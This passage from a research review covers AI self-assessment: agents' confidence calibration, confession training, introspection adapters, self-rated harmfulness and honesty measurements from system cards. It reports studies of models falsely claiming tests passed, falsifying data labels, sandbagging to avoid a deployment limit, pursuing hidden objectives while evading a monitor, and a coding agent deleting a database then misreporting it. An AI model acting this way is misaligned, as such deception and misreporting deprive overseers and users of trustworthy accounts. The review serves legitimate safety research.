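| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 61% | 47% | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

Gemini's reviewers predicted that 77% of the patches would work, but only 22% did. Its estimates before the work averaged 99%, which left almost no room to distinguish one task from another. For all three models, the estimates before the work ranked the tasks slightly better than the ordinary reviews did. With only 100 tasks, this difference may be due to chance. For Claude's ordinary reviews, for example, the confidence interval for the AUROC ran from 0.42 to 0.67.

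Kaddour and colleagues suspect that seeing a plausible patch raises the reviewer's confidence. On one task, the agent that saw only the code gave a 45% chance of success and raised the concern that nobody could know the exact name of a browser setting without an outside reference. The reviewer saw a sensible-looking patch and gave 82%, but the patch failed.

Confidence usually fell during the work. Claude's average estimate dropped from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, below its actual success rate. The drop didn't help predict success, because estimates fell by similar amounts on tasks that succeeded and tasks that failed, and Claude's fell slightly more on the successes. In the SWE-bench Verified experiment, the Sonnet models had instead grown more confident. One difference is that those models were judging work as they did it, while the agents here were reading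 someone else's record and had instructions to look for signs of confusion. Whether confidence rises or falls may depend on such details.

Asking the reviewer to look for bugs reduced calibration error from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude, at about twice the cost. In one case, an ordinary reviewer estimated an 85% chance that a one-line patch was correct. The reviewer looking for bugs estimated 25% because it noticed that another function would still leave out the new field, and the patch did fail.

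When most patches fail, lowering the average estimate automatically improves calibration, so the researchers checked whether the instruction lowered confidence more for failing patches than for working ones. GPT's estimates fell about equally, by 11 points for working patches and 12 for failing ones, and ordinary recalibration brought its calibration error down to 0.01. Claude's fell by 8 and 16 points, and Gemini's by 5 and 18. The larger drops for failing patches suggest that Claude and Gemini did find real bugs, although neither model's difference was statistically significant on its own.

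Even the improved estimates were poor forecasts. Always predicting Claude's average success rate of 27% would give a Brier score of 0.20, which is better than the 0.26 for the reviews that looked for bugs. For GPT, the corresponding scores are 0.23 and 0.31.

### Judging a finished answer after a long search

In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) had five open models answer hard questions by searching the web, in runs of up to 80 tool calls, and state their confidence at every step. Final stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an average AUROC of 0.85, better than measures based on token probabilities, but no measure exceeded 0.60 halfway through the runs.

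The researchers attribute this to agents often abandoning one line of search for another. On one set of questions, 87% of runs contained at least one switch, and the average was 8.5 per run. An agent that is 70% sure of its current lead may drop it ten steps later, so the 70% is weak evidence of how the run will end. Confidence started to track correctness only after the last switch. Agents on command-line tasks changed direction less often, and their confidence at the halfway point was more informative, with AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.78 in the three models tested.

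At the end of a search, the agent rates a short answer that it can compare with the clues in the question, so its final report resembles a report about a single answer. This may be why these reports worked better than the reviews of patches, where the reviewer had to judge code it couldn't run. Final AUROCs were 0.79 to 0.87 on the command-line tasks, where the agents could try things out.

Li, Yu and colleagues compared two ways of acting on an agent's low confidence. One made the agent stop and reflect whenever its confidence dropped during the run. The other let it finish, then restarted the task if its final confidence was below 90%, with a warning that the earlier answer was probably wrong. For a similar number of steps, restarting gave more correct answers on all three sets of questions. The agents' raw confidence was still much too high. Halfway through a run, it averaged 77%, but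 the agents succeeded 31% of the time.

### Newer models

Developers have since replaced all the models that Kaddour and colleagues tested, as well as GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the newest in the contract experiment. In *PersonaCodeBench* (2026), GPT-6 Astra passed 80.8% of a small sample of SWE-bench Pro tasks. If a model with that success rate still put its chance of success at 77% on every task, it would no longer be overconfident overall, but it would be no better at predicting which tasks it could do. A shrinking gap between confidence and success rate on an old benchmark is therefore weak evidence of better self-assessment. The test has to include tasks that the new models often fail.

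*EmbodiedMonitor* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight newer models, including GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, on 100 household tasks in a simulator. The tasks ranged from waving a hand to cleaning up a stain and then sitting down. The simulator sometimes made an action fail or undid earlier work without telling the model. Before, during and after each task, the model listed which of the task's requirements it would meet or had met, and stated how sure it was that the list was exactly right.

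Before starting, the models generally predicted near-complete success. Their calibration error ranged from 0.14 for GPT-6.1 Terra to 0.55 for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, and recalibration on other tasks reduced it to between 0.07 and 0.13 for every model. Discrimination was better than in the repair study, with AUROCs between 0.72 and 0.87. But the tasks may have been fairly easy to rank, because a model could do well just by predicting more success at waving than at a household chore with several parts.

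As the tasks went on, the models' forecasts of the final result became more accurate, but their judgements of current progress got worse. In the last third of the work, the models overestimated how much they had completed by 11 to 22 percentage points. They often counted an action as progress when it had changed nothing relevant to the task. One model dropped the bread it was supposed to eat, saw that its hand was empty and concluded that it had finished eating. After such false reports of progress, the models became more confident that the whole task would succeed.

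Even very strong models overestimate themselves on difficult work. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 unsolved conjectures in geometric analysis, all of which it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling, and state a probability for each. The model then spent about three weeks working on them. The researchers left out 13 that were already solved or badly stated. Of the remaining 87, the model solved nine, with proofs that a computer checked:

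| Stated chance | Conjectures | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 2 |
| 60–69% | 19 | 1 |
| 70–79% | 17 | 3 |
| 80–89% | 8 | 3 |
| 90–99% | 1 | 0 |

The model solved nine open conjectures, but its own estimates implied that it would solve about 54. The estimates had an AUROC of 0.714, so they were still useful for deciding which conjectures to try first. The model solved 24% of the conjectures it had given itself at least a 75% chance of solving, compared with 7% of the others.

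The design probably exaggerates the overconfidence. The model chose the conjectures using its own estimates, so the list is skewed towards ones it had overrated. The list also excludes conjectures the model rated below 50%, and a wider range of difficulty might have made the ranking look better. Some of the solved conjectures shared a proof strategy, so the AUROC is based on fewer than nine independent successes.

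Both studies found that models' estimates of their own success were far too high but gave some indication of which tasks would succeed. *Blind Spots* (2026) adds that models lower their estimates too little when tasks get harder. On one set of command-line tasks, GLM-5.2 overestimated its success by 13 points and the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B by 38. On a harder set, these gaps grew to 15 and 41. In contrast, *Your Agents Are Not Time Aware* found that coding agents are too pessimistic about their speed, consistently overestimating how long they will take.

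### Easy tasks and good attempts

An agent's confidence figures can have a good AUROC even if they don't help predict which attempts at a given task will succeed. Suppose an agent attempts an easy task and a hard task four times each. It states 75% on every attempt at the easy task and succeeds three times, and it states 25% on every attempt at the hard one and succeeds once. The figures are perfectly calibrated. Pairing each of the four successes with each of the four failures gives 16 pairs. The success has the higher figure in nine pairs, and six are ties, so the AUROC is (9 + 3)/16, or 0.75. But the figures only separate the easy task from the hard one, because the agent states the same figure on every attempt at the same task.

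*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) therefore measures two abilities separately. Between-task discrimination compares the agent's average confidence on different tasks to show whether it can tell easy tasks from hard ones. Within-task discrimination compares successful and failed attempts at the same task to show whether the agent can tell when an attempt is going well. In the example, if each task is classed as easy or hard, the agent scores 1 between tasks and 0.5 within them.

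Before an agent starts a task, nothing distinguishes one attempt from another, so even an ideal confidence estimate made at that point can only be the agent's success rate on that task. That rate is enough to decide which tasks to give the agent. Deciding whether to stop an attempt under way, or which of several finished attempts to keep, also requires estimates that distinguish good attempts from bad ones at the same task.

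Current agents would gain a lot from being able to reliably recognise their good attempts. In *Multi-step SWE* (2026), a test of long programming tasks, Gemini 4 Argon succeeded in 10.1% of its attempts but solved 27.5% of the tasks at least once. Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded in 18.5% of its attempts and solved 31.9% of the tasks within four tries. An agent with this ability would come close to the higher figures by trying each task several times and submitting its best attempt.

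Hathidara tried to train this ability with reinforcement learning. The agent, Qwen2.5-7B (a small model from 2024), played ALFWorld, a text game about household chores. In each round it attempted four tasks six times each and stated its confidence at every step. The reward used the squared error between the confidence at each step and the final outcome of the attempt. Damani and colleagues also used a squared error, but for single answers.

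Training reduced calibration error from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, depending on the version of the reward. Much of that improvement came from lower confidence overall. Average confidence fell from 48% to between 8% and 16%, closer to the 5.7% of steps that belonged to successful attempts. But the agent also got better at distinguishing attempts that would succeed from those that would fail, with AUROCs over the first three steps rising from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79. A version trained only to write its confidence in the right format did not improve significantly. In the attempts that produced the most confident tenth of early steps, the untrained agent succeeded 49% of the time and the trained agents 56% to 66%.

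Most of the gain was in distinguishing between tasks. The trained agent recognised from its first step which tasks it was likely to fail, whereas the untrained one usually stated about 50% until it saw the result of its first action. Within-task discrimination over the first three steps was 0.61 before training and 0.59 to 0.66 afterwards, and no version met the success criterion Hathidara had set in advance.

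The reward is part of the reason. If an agent fails all six attempts at a task, every step of every attempt has the same label, so training pushes its confidence in that task towards zero from the start. The agent can avoid much of the penalty by learning which tasks it always fails. Hathidara suggests adding a training signal that compares attempts at the same task. For example, the agent could earn a reward only if it is more confident in a successful attempt than in a failed one.

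Models may be able to learn this ability in some settings. In TextWorld, another text game, the same training raised within-task AUROC by 0.07 over the first three steps of an attempt, but the gain disappeared over the full attempt. A larger Qwen model showed a small overall improvement in ALFWorld. It is unclear whether these results apply to current models, which are far more capable and work on far longer tasks.

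Failed attempts at a task often run longer, so if an agent became less confident with every step, its confidence would seem to predict failure. A fair test therefore has to compare attempts at the same point in the task. Hathidara trained an agent on recorded attempts, and its confidence had AUROCs of 0.68 to 0.85 in three environments. A formula that used only the step number and the length of the output scored 0.79 to 0.86, and did better than the agent's confidence in two of the three.

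### Evidence that would settle the question

The most useful experiment would have current models attempt each of several hundred long tasks many times, stating their confidence before they start and at fixed points during the work. The researchers would report between-task and within-task discrimination separately. A large sample matters because the confidence intervals in the repair study extended about 0.12 on either side of each AUROC, and halving that would take roughly four times as many tasks.

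The tasks should also include many that some models can do and others can't. The contract experiment used tasks that every model had solved or every model had failed, so a model could do well just by recognising what is hard for language models in general. To test whether a model knows about its own ability in particular, researchers could ask a different model to make the same predictions from the same information.

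A model's ability to judge its individual answers has to be tested separately from its ability to judge which kinds of task it does well. In *Self-Preservation in Language Models* (2026), Qwen3-4B was better than the smaller Qwen3-1.7B at judging its individual answers, but worse at ranking seven kinds of task by how well it did on them.

Finally, the researchers should check whether the reports improve decisions. They could repeat the contract experiment with long tasks and varying penalties, and compare the model's profit with that of a simple rule based on its past success rate for each kind of task. If the model's advance confidence, once recalibrated, beat that rule on new tasks, it would be worth using to assign work. If the confidence an agent reported during a task separated successes from failures at near chance until the end, nobody should use it to decide when to stop the agent.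 Barkan and colleagues propose similar measurements in controlled tests where models try to get past a monitor, to find out how much the ability to judge itself would help a model do harm.

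## Whether models truthfully report their own failures and misconduct

An agent that overestimates its chance of fixing a bug may be honestly mistaken, but if it says that tests passed when it never ran them, its own log shows that the report is false. *Spilling the Beans* (Li, Phuong and Tan, 2026) cites a press report about a Replit coding agent that deleted a live company database and then gave the user a false account of what it had done. The paper also cites a study in which OpenAI's reasoning model o1 mostly kept denying actions such as disabling an oversight mechanism when researchers asked about them.

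Sceptics argue that a model's account of its own conduct is least likely to be true when training has rewarded the model for looking successful, which is also when evaluators need the account most. Suppose an agent can't solve a task, and a judge model scores its final message. An admission of failure scores 0. A claim of success scores 1 if the judge accepts it and 0 otherwise. If the judge accepts half of these claims, they score 0.5 on average, so reinforcement learning makes them more common. The agent may keep making false claims when an evaluator later asks what it did.

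Evaluators ask models about their own failures and misconduct partly because an admission is easier to check than a denial. If an agent writes that it edited a test file to make a failing test pass, a reviewer can open that file, whereas checking a claim that it did nothing wrong requires searching the whole log. An open question can also reveal a problem that nobody has built a test for, because the evaluator doesn't have to know in advance what to look for.

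### Confessions

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to stop rewarding models for false accounts of their own behavior. The model produces a second output, called a confession, and training rewards this output only for honesty. OpenAI tried the method on a version of GPT-5 Thinking.

The model first answers the user, and the usual reward model scores the answer for qualities such as correctness, style and safety. A system message, which is an instruction from the developer, then asks for a report on that answer. The report has to list the instructions the answer should have followed, including unstated ones, assess whether the answer followed each one, and name any ambiguities or difficult judgement calls. A separate reward model scores the report for completeness and accuracy. This score doesn't affect the reward for the answer, so a model that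 cheated keeps any reward it got by cheating and gets more for admitting it.

In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternate between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, although the real counts were different. In its confession, it listed the word counts as an instruction it had tried and failed to follow.

The reward model can score a confession without information about whether the answer complied. OpenAI points out that a developer with that information could penalise the violation directly and wouldn't need a confession. But this means the model being trained could in principle earn reward for a false confession, just as it does for an answer that only appears to comply.

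Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, argue that honesty is usually the easier way to earn the reward. Suppose a genuine solution to a hard programming task has a 10% chance of passing the tests, and a cheat has a 50% chance of fooling them. Training then favours the cheat. For the confession, let h be the chance that the judge rewards a true admission and d the chance that it rewards a false denial. Training favours honesty whenever

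h > d

Even if d is 0.5, h will probably be higher, because a model that cheated can point to the line where it did so, and the judge then needs to check only that line.

OpenAI tested this with a judge that was bad at counting words and scored both the answers and the confessions. The model learned to fool the judge with false word counts, so the judge became worse at spotting answers that broke the rule. Over the same period, the confessions became more accurate, until the model admitted nearly 100% of its failures. However, word counts are a favourable case, because even a poor judge can probably confirm the error once a confession has named the offending sentence. If a model deliberately gives a wrong answer that looks like an ordinary mistake, the judge has much less evidence to use, and d could be as high as h.

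Across a range of tests designed to provoke misconduct, the chance that the model broke an instruction and then failed to confess averaged 4.4%. This seems to be a share of all replies, including those that followed their instructions, so it isn't the share of violations that the model failed to confess. That share would be 11% if the model broke an instruction in 40% of replies, and 44% if it did so in 10%.

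According to OpenAI, almost all of the missed confessions came from confusion, either because the instructions were ambiguous or because the model didn't realise it had made a mistake. If so, the training largely removed the incentive to deceive. But confessions can't reveal errors that the model doesn't notice, and the results on coding agents suggest there are many of these. Researchers may also find it hard to tell whether a model that failed to confess was confused or was making a convincing excuse.

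Barak and colleagues later compared confessions before and after a newer version of the training. Training made the model much more likely to list its misconduct as a failure instead of saying it was unsure. It made little difference when the model had behaved well, because the model seldom accused itself falsely even before training.

In one apparent exception, the model was told that the developer would not deploy it if it scored above 50%. In most of the cases where it seemed not to report its misconduct, the model admitted to submitting wrong answers but did not say that it had done so to stay below the limit. A reviewer could confirm the wrong answers by marking the test, but could confirm the motive only from the model's reasoning or internals. More generally, when a model deliberately underperforms, its reports of its capability are not reliable evidence, because its low scores will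 appear to confirm them.

Many developers already read a model's written reasoning to look for misconduct. Unlike this monitoring, confessions also worked when the model wrote no reasoning. But on tests of whether a hint or bias had influenced an answer, a monitor that read confessions often did worse than one that read the reasoning. Barak and colleagues also warn that because confessions have a fixed structure, a model might honestly answer evaluators' questions but leave out problems they didn't know to ask about. Confessions are therefore better for getting admissions that people can check than for discovering new kinds of problems.

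### Training models to admit factual errors

Confession training requires a judge to score every report. Li, Phuong and Tan tried a much smaller intervention, fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on 770 short conversations. They wrote 385 school-level questions and used each one twice, once with the model giving the right answer and once with it giving a wrong one. In both versions, the user then asks whether the answer was true, and the model replies honestly. The fine-tuning included the wrong answers, so GPT-4.1 learned both to make the errors and to admit them.

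The researchers then tested whether the habit carried over to hidden objectives. In four tasks lasting 20 to 150 turns, the model had to help a user while secretly doing something else. In one, it had to plan a day trip while sharing the user's location indefinitely with an outside email address. The system prompt contained the hidden objective and told the model to keep it confidential. In control runs, the model had only the user's task. After each run, the researchers asked the model to choose between saying it had hidden goals and saying it had none.

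They scored the answers with F1, which combines precision, the share of admissions that are true, with recall, the share of hidden objectives that the model admits:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If a model admitted 19 of 20 hidden objectives and made no false admissions, its precision would be 1, its recall 0.95 and its F1 0.97. The original GPT-4.1 never admitted a hidden objective, so its F1 was 0. The fine-tuned version averaged 0.98, with false admissions in at most 1% of cases.

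Li, Phuong and Tan also divided each objective into three details and questioned the model ten times about each run. They counted a detail as revealed only if it came up in at least five of the ten sessions. The fine-tuned model revealed between 28% and 100% of the details, depending on the task, while the original model revealed none.

This is a large effect for so little training, but the hidden objective was in the model's prompt. The model had to repeat text it could see, so the test mostly measured disclosure rather than self-knowledge. The admissions also described what the prompt had told the model to do, whether or not it had succeeded. Success rates ranged from 45% to 100%, and the fine-tuning didn't lower them significantly. The model still pursued its hidden objectives and evaded the monitor, but it now admitted the objectives when questioned.

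The fine-tuned model may have made some of the admissions because it was less likely to obey system prompts. The system prompt included an instruction to keep the objective secret, and in a separate test the model followed system prompts over conflicting user instructions 61% of the time, down from 72%. Li, Phuong and Tan think this contributed to the result but was not the main cause. They recommend tests in which an honest answer doesn't break an instruction.

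When the researchers supplied the wrong answers and trained the model only on the admissions, it revealed no details of any hidden objective. The model apparently had to learn to admit its own errors.

The other variation used very hard questions that GPT-4.1 always got wrong, usually with the same wrong answer. Training the model to say, correctly, that this answer was false mostly removed the gain in honesty about hidden objectives. Much of the gain returned when the model was instead trained to call the answer true, as it apparently believed. The training seems to have carried over to hidden objectives because it taught the model to report its own beliefs, even when they were wrong.

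The model's answers also depended on how the question was worded. It was more likely to admit having a hidden goal than to admit that its behaviour could cause harm. Some of its denials of harm may have been sincere, because some of the objectives, such as booking needlessly expensive flights, were not clearly harmful.

### Introspection adapters

A model that learned an objective during training has no written statement of it to repeat, and may be unable to describe it. *Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by training an add-on that makes a model describe behaviours it has learned.

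The researchers fine-tuned hundreds of copies of Llama 3.3 70B, each to have a known behaviour. For example, one copy downplayed fire risks, and another introduced new errors when a user asked it to fix spelling. They then trained a single adapter, attached to each copy in turn, to make the copy correctly describe its own behaviour when asked general questions about its unusual characteristics. Training changed only the adapter. Because the adapter had to produce a different answer for each copy, it could not succeed by memorising a single description.

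At first, the adapter often produced plausible descriptions of behaviours that a copy didn't have. To reduce this, the researchers collected reports from copies they had held back, had a judge model rate each report for accuracy from 1 to 10, and trained the adapter to favour the higher-rated ones.

The main test was AuditBench, a set of 56 models that each have one of 14 concerning behaviours, such as subtly promoting a country's political interests. Other researchers had trained these models to deny the behaviour when asked. An investigating agent questioned each model with the help of an auditing tool, then made ten guesses about the behaviour, and succeeded if any of them was right. The agent succeeded 59% of the time with the adapter, 53% with the next best tool, and 44% with the best tool that read the models' internals.

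The adapter also produced a correct description at least once for 50 of the 56 models, but an evaluator who doesn't know the answer can't tell which of its many descriptions is correct.

Some of the other tests suggest that a report can reveal a problem nobody was looking for. Nine models had learned to comply with harmful requests written in code while behaving normally in plain language, and the adapter's training had included nothing similar. A procedure that condensed the adapter's reports into five guesses identified the problem in 57.8% of runs. The reports mentioned compliance with harmful requests but not the code. In another test, a model had learned dozens of habits for exploiting the biases of a reward model. With the adapter, it described 16 of 52 such habits, including one that nobody had trained into it directly. Without the adapter, it described two. But it never stated that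 the aim of all these habits was to get a high score from the reward model.

False positives are the main weakness. Shenoy and colleagues applied an adapter to two models that other researchers had trained to sandbag, and 33.0% of the responses described some kind of deliberate underperformance, though the descriptions didn't match the models' specific behaviours. Similar models that did not sandbag produced such reports in 15.8% of responses. This is still progress, because ten earlier methods had failed to detect the sandbagging models reliably.

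Suppose one model in 20 sandbags, and an evaluator takes a single response from each of 1,000 models. About 17 of the 50 sandbagging models would report it, but so would about 150 of the other 950, so only about one report in ten would be correct. Taking 100 responses from each model would help, because a sandbagging model would report sandbagging about 33 times and a model that isn't sandbagging about 16 times. However, other models might have false-positive rates well above 15.8%, and the test included only two sandbagging models, so nobody can set a reliable threshold yet.

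The reports also depend on which behaviours the adapter saw in training. In one comparison on misaligned AuditBench models, adding harmless behaviours to the training set, such as playing a medical expert, reduced the share of correct descriptions from 40.5% to 25.6%. On the unmodified Llama model, many of the reported behaviours came from the adapter's training set, not the model.

A sceptic could say that the adapter is a probe that outputs sentences. Researchers train both on labelled examples, and both can report things the model itself would deny. On this view, a correct description is evidence that the information is present in the model, but not that the model is honest or knows itself.

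Shenoy and colleagues reply that the adapter brings out an ability the model already has. In tests on Qwen3-14B, an adapter confined to one layer and reduced to the simplest possible form achieved 68.9% of the full adapter's performance. Adding one fixed vector to the activations of a single layer made correct reports 2.38 times as frequent as they were without any adapter. Because the vector is the same for every model, the differences between the descriptions must come from the models. This answers part of the objection, since an ordinary probe doesn't make the model put the information into words. But the researchers don't claim that the reports are introspection in Binder and colleagues' strict sense, and the grounding dispute also applies here.

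The practical limits may matter more to an evaluator. Using an adapter requires access to the model's weights, and training one requires hundreds of specially prepared models. An adapter also works better on behaviours added after its training than on ones the starting model already had. In a test of two behaviours, the rate of correct reports was 22% to 26% when the behaviour was added later and 8% to 10% when the starting model already had it. Developers would often want to find problems that were already in the starting model.

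### Models that rate themselves as harmful

Some models report misconduct without being trained to. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) studied emergent misalignment, a side effect in which fine-tuning a model on bad examples of one narrow kind makes it harmful in many other ways. They fine-tuned three sizes of GPT-4.1 on either 800 wrong trivia answers or 6,000 pieces of insecure code. They then fine-tuned the same models on correct answers or secure code to reverse the damage.

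At each stage, they gave the models 320 prompts designed to provoke abuse, stereotypes or dangerous advice, and another model scored the replies. They took ten replies to each prompt and kept only the most harmful. They also had the models rate themselves in four ways. A model might choose between "harmless" and "harmful", for example, or answer an unrelated question in one of two languages that stood for the two traits. The prompts contained no examples of the model's own behaviour. All scores run from 0 to 1:

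| Fine-tuned on | Harmfulness, misaligned | Self-rating, misaligned | Harmfulness, realigned | Self-rating, realigned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.43 | 0.14 |
| Code | 0.39 | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.23 |

The original models had an average harmfulness of 0.07 and rated themselves close to zero. Across all 15 versions, the rank correlation between harmfulness and self-rating was 0.79. Vaugrante and colleagues conclude that developers can get useful information about a model's safety by asking it.

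The correlation makes the ratings look more dependable than they are. It largely reflects the very large gap between the misaligned versions and the others, and the ratings can be wrong about smaller differences. The realigned trivia models were slightly more harmful than the misaligned code models (0.43 compared with 0.39) but rated themselves less than half as harmful (0.14 compared with 0.36). A developer who relied on self-ratings to check whether retraining had worked would have approved models that could still produce very harmful replies. Most of the remaining harm came from the two smaller sizes, since the full GPT-4.1 trivia model returned to 0.18.

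How the researchers measured harm may explain part of this gap. They kept the worst of ten replies, so a model that was usually harmless but sometimes very harmful would get a high harm score, even though it could reasonably rate itself as mostly harmless. A developer would still want to know about the occasional harmful reply.

It is also unclear what the self-ratings are based on. Fine-tuning may teach the model to play a villain, and fictional villains often describe themselves as villains. The self-rating would then be part of the role and wouldn't require the model to examine its conduct. It would still be a useful warning sign if the role and the harmful behaviour appeared and disappeared together, but in the realigned trivia models the self-description seems to have faded faster than the behaviour. The models also had no incentive to hide their misalignment, so the experiment provides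 little evidence about models that do.

### Stated tendencies and later behaviour

Evaluators may also ask a model how it tends to behave, hoping to predict what it will do. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, tested this with 11 models on four tasks, which measured risk-taking in a card game, giving in to social pressure (sycophancy), honesty about confidence, and implicit bias. For the self-reports, they adapted a psychology questionnaire that asks about attitudes and intentions towards one specific behaviour. They varied settings such as temperature and system prompt to get about 54 pairs of self-report and behaviour for each model and task.

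In half of the tests, the model filled in the questionnaire and did the task in the same conversation. In the other half, it did the task in a new conversation with the same settings. For each task, one of the main questionnaire scales correlated with behaviour as follows:

| Task | Same conversation | Separate conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty about confidence | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 |
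| Risk-taking | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 |

Without the implicit bias task, the correlation between models' self-reports and their behaviour within one conversation averaged 0.40, about as high as in studies of people. But in the same conversation, a model can see what it wrote about itself and may simply act accordingly. This seems to have happened with sycophancy. The models described their sycophancy similarly whether the test used one conversation or separate ones, with a correlation of 0.59, but their behaviour in one kind of test was unrelated to their behaviour in the other.

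The correlation for implicit bias was stable but negative. The more firmly a model stated that it intended to avoid bias, the more stereotyped its answers tended to be. Taking these reports at face value would mislead an evaluator, but one who knew the correlation was negative could still use them to predict how stereotyped a model's answers would be.

Only two of the 11 models, Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B, kept a clearly positive overall correlation in separate conversations. Qwen 235B's fell from 0.72 to −0.14. General personality questionnaires, which are popular in research on language models, predicted almost nothing even within one conversation. Giving the models detailed personas made their self-reports more stable but no more predictive.

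These results are a good reason to distrust a model's answer to "Would you deceive a user?", especially if the evaluator then tests the model in the same conversation. They are less of a problem for confessions, which concern an action the model has just taken, usually one that is still visible in the conversation.

### False claims by released models

Developers now measure how often their models misreport work in ordinary use, where nobody asks for a confession. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with that model in September, describes two such tests. In the first, the model does coding tasks chosen to tempt it into false claims, such as saying that it has verified something when it hasn't. In the second, it gets a question that calls for a web search, but the search tool is unavailable, and the test records whether its final message fails to mention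 this. OpenAI later ran updated versions of both tests on two other models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. The last two columns show how many times higher the older model's failure rate was at maximum reasoning effort:

| New model | Older model | False claims about coding | Missing search tool not mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | 4 | 10 |
| GPT-6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Sol | Nearly 8 | Nearly 16 |
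| GPT-6 Luna | GPT-5.6 Luna | More than 3 | Nearly 3 |

These are large improvements, but a fourfold reduction could mean a fall from 40% to 10% or from 4% to 1%, and the difference matters to a user who relies on an agent's summary. Failure rates should be lower in normal use, because OpenAI chose the coding tasks to provoke dishonesty and left out the standard instructions that discourage dishonesty in its products.

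OpenAI also reran 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff with Astra and its predecessor. A monitor flagged minor misbehaviour in 13.62% of Astra's runs and 19.46% of its predecessor's, and it flagged deception and concealed uncertainty less often in Astra's runs. But the monitor relied on the models' written reasoning, and Astra is less likely to include incriminating information there, according to the same system card. Part of the decline may therefore be due to the monitor missing more of Astra's misconduct. If written reasoning continues to become less revealing, developers will have more need for reports such as confessions.

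In a simulated research task by the evaluation group Apollo Research, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. When Apollo asked follow-up questions, Astra sometimes repeated the false claims to a human or withheld a correction. The numbers are small, but they suggest that a model can become much less likely to misreport its work without reliably admitting it afterwards. Apollo gives the low rate little weight as evidence of alignment, because in 50.6% of samples at the highest reasoning setting, Astra's reasoning mentioned that it might be in a test.

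The results for Claude models are also mixed. Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), an agency's review of Anthropic's system card for those models, puts the rate of dishonest code summaries at 4.6% for Fable 5 and 65.2% for the older Sonnet 4.6. Three months later, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 was less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. It was more willing to assert claims it knew to be false when a system prompt asked it to. Anthropic's monitoring found no sandbagging or long-term strategic deception in that model. The company replaced it in November with version 5.2, which may behave differently. Summarising code honestly and resisting an instruction to lie are different abilities, so a developer has to test both.

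### Testing reports on planted misconduct

To determine how far evaluators can trust these reports, researchers would need to test models that they had trained to misbehave in known ways, as in AuditBench, so that the models couldn't simply read about the misconduct in their prompts. The training should also reward the models for hiding the misconduct, which neither the hidden-objective experiment nor the self-rating experiment did.

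Some of the planted misconduct should leave evidence in the log, such as an edited test file, and some should leave none, such as a deliberate error that looks like an honest one. The argument for confessions predicts good results in the first case but is much less certain in the second. The researchers would ask both general and specific questions, and would include well-behaved models to measure false admissions. They should report the share of violations that each model admits, because the share of all replies that are accurate can be high even when a model denies most of its violations. If a model admitted all of 300 violations, they could be 95% confident that it would fail to admit no more than about 1% of violations of the same kind.

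A second model should read the same logs and look for the same misconduct. If it found as much as the first model admitted, the first model's reports would save effort but add no information. Barak and colleagues propose a related comparison between a model's confessions about its own replies and its confessions about another model's replies. A model still has access to the activations behind its own replies, which could help it confess accurately, but Barak and colleagues had not yet tested this.

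Finally, the researchers should continue ordinary training and repeat the whole test, because behaviour and self-description can change at different rates, as they did in the realigned GPT-4.1 models. Evaluators could begin to treat a denial as evidence of good conduct if models still often admitted misconduct that leaves no trace. If models admitted only what a careful reader could find in the log, evaluators should use admissions as leads and give denials almost no weight.

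## Whether stated confidence helps people rely on AI correctly

Someone who asks a chatbot a question usually has only the reply, unlike an evaluator, who can often check a model's confession against a log. The person must judge from the reply's wording whether to accept, check or ignore the answer. Yona and colleagues want models to hedge so that readers know which answers to check, but this works only if readers understand the hedges and act on them. *I’m Not Sure, But…* (2024) reports that displays of uncertainty in earlier AI systems made people more vigilant and improved their performance. But overreliance on AI has been hard to reduce, and some remedies, such as explanations, have made it worse.

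A reader can misjudge how likely a model's answer is to be right for three reasons. The model's internal confidence may be a poor guide to whether the answer is right, its wording may not match its internal confidence, or the reader may misread how much confidence the wording expresses. Suppose a model has 50% internal confidence that a composer died in 1874, and half of the answers it holds with that confidence are right. Its internal confidence is accurate, but it may write "He died in 1874" with no hedge. Or it may write "I think he died in 1874", and the reader may take this to mean 80%.

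How well a model conveys uncertainty depends heavily on the form of its reply. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) tested a model on scenarios that called for uncertainty. The model wrongly expressed certainty in 14% of them when it replied in words, 27% when it could abstain, and 80% when it had to give a number, so even a careful reader could have learned very little from the numbers.

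### What readers infer from an answer

To find out how much of a model's internal confidence reaches its readers, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, ran experiments with 301 people. Each person saw 40 questions with a model's answers and explanations, and estimated the chance that each answer was right. The researchers took internal confidence from token probabilities and did not show it to participants. In the first experiment, 122 people read explanations in the models' ordinary style:

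| Model and questions | AUROC, internal confidence | AUROC, readers' estimates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.751 | 0.589 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.746 | 0.602 |
| GPT-4o mini, trivia | 0.781 | 0.592 |

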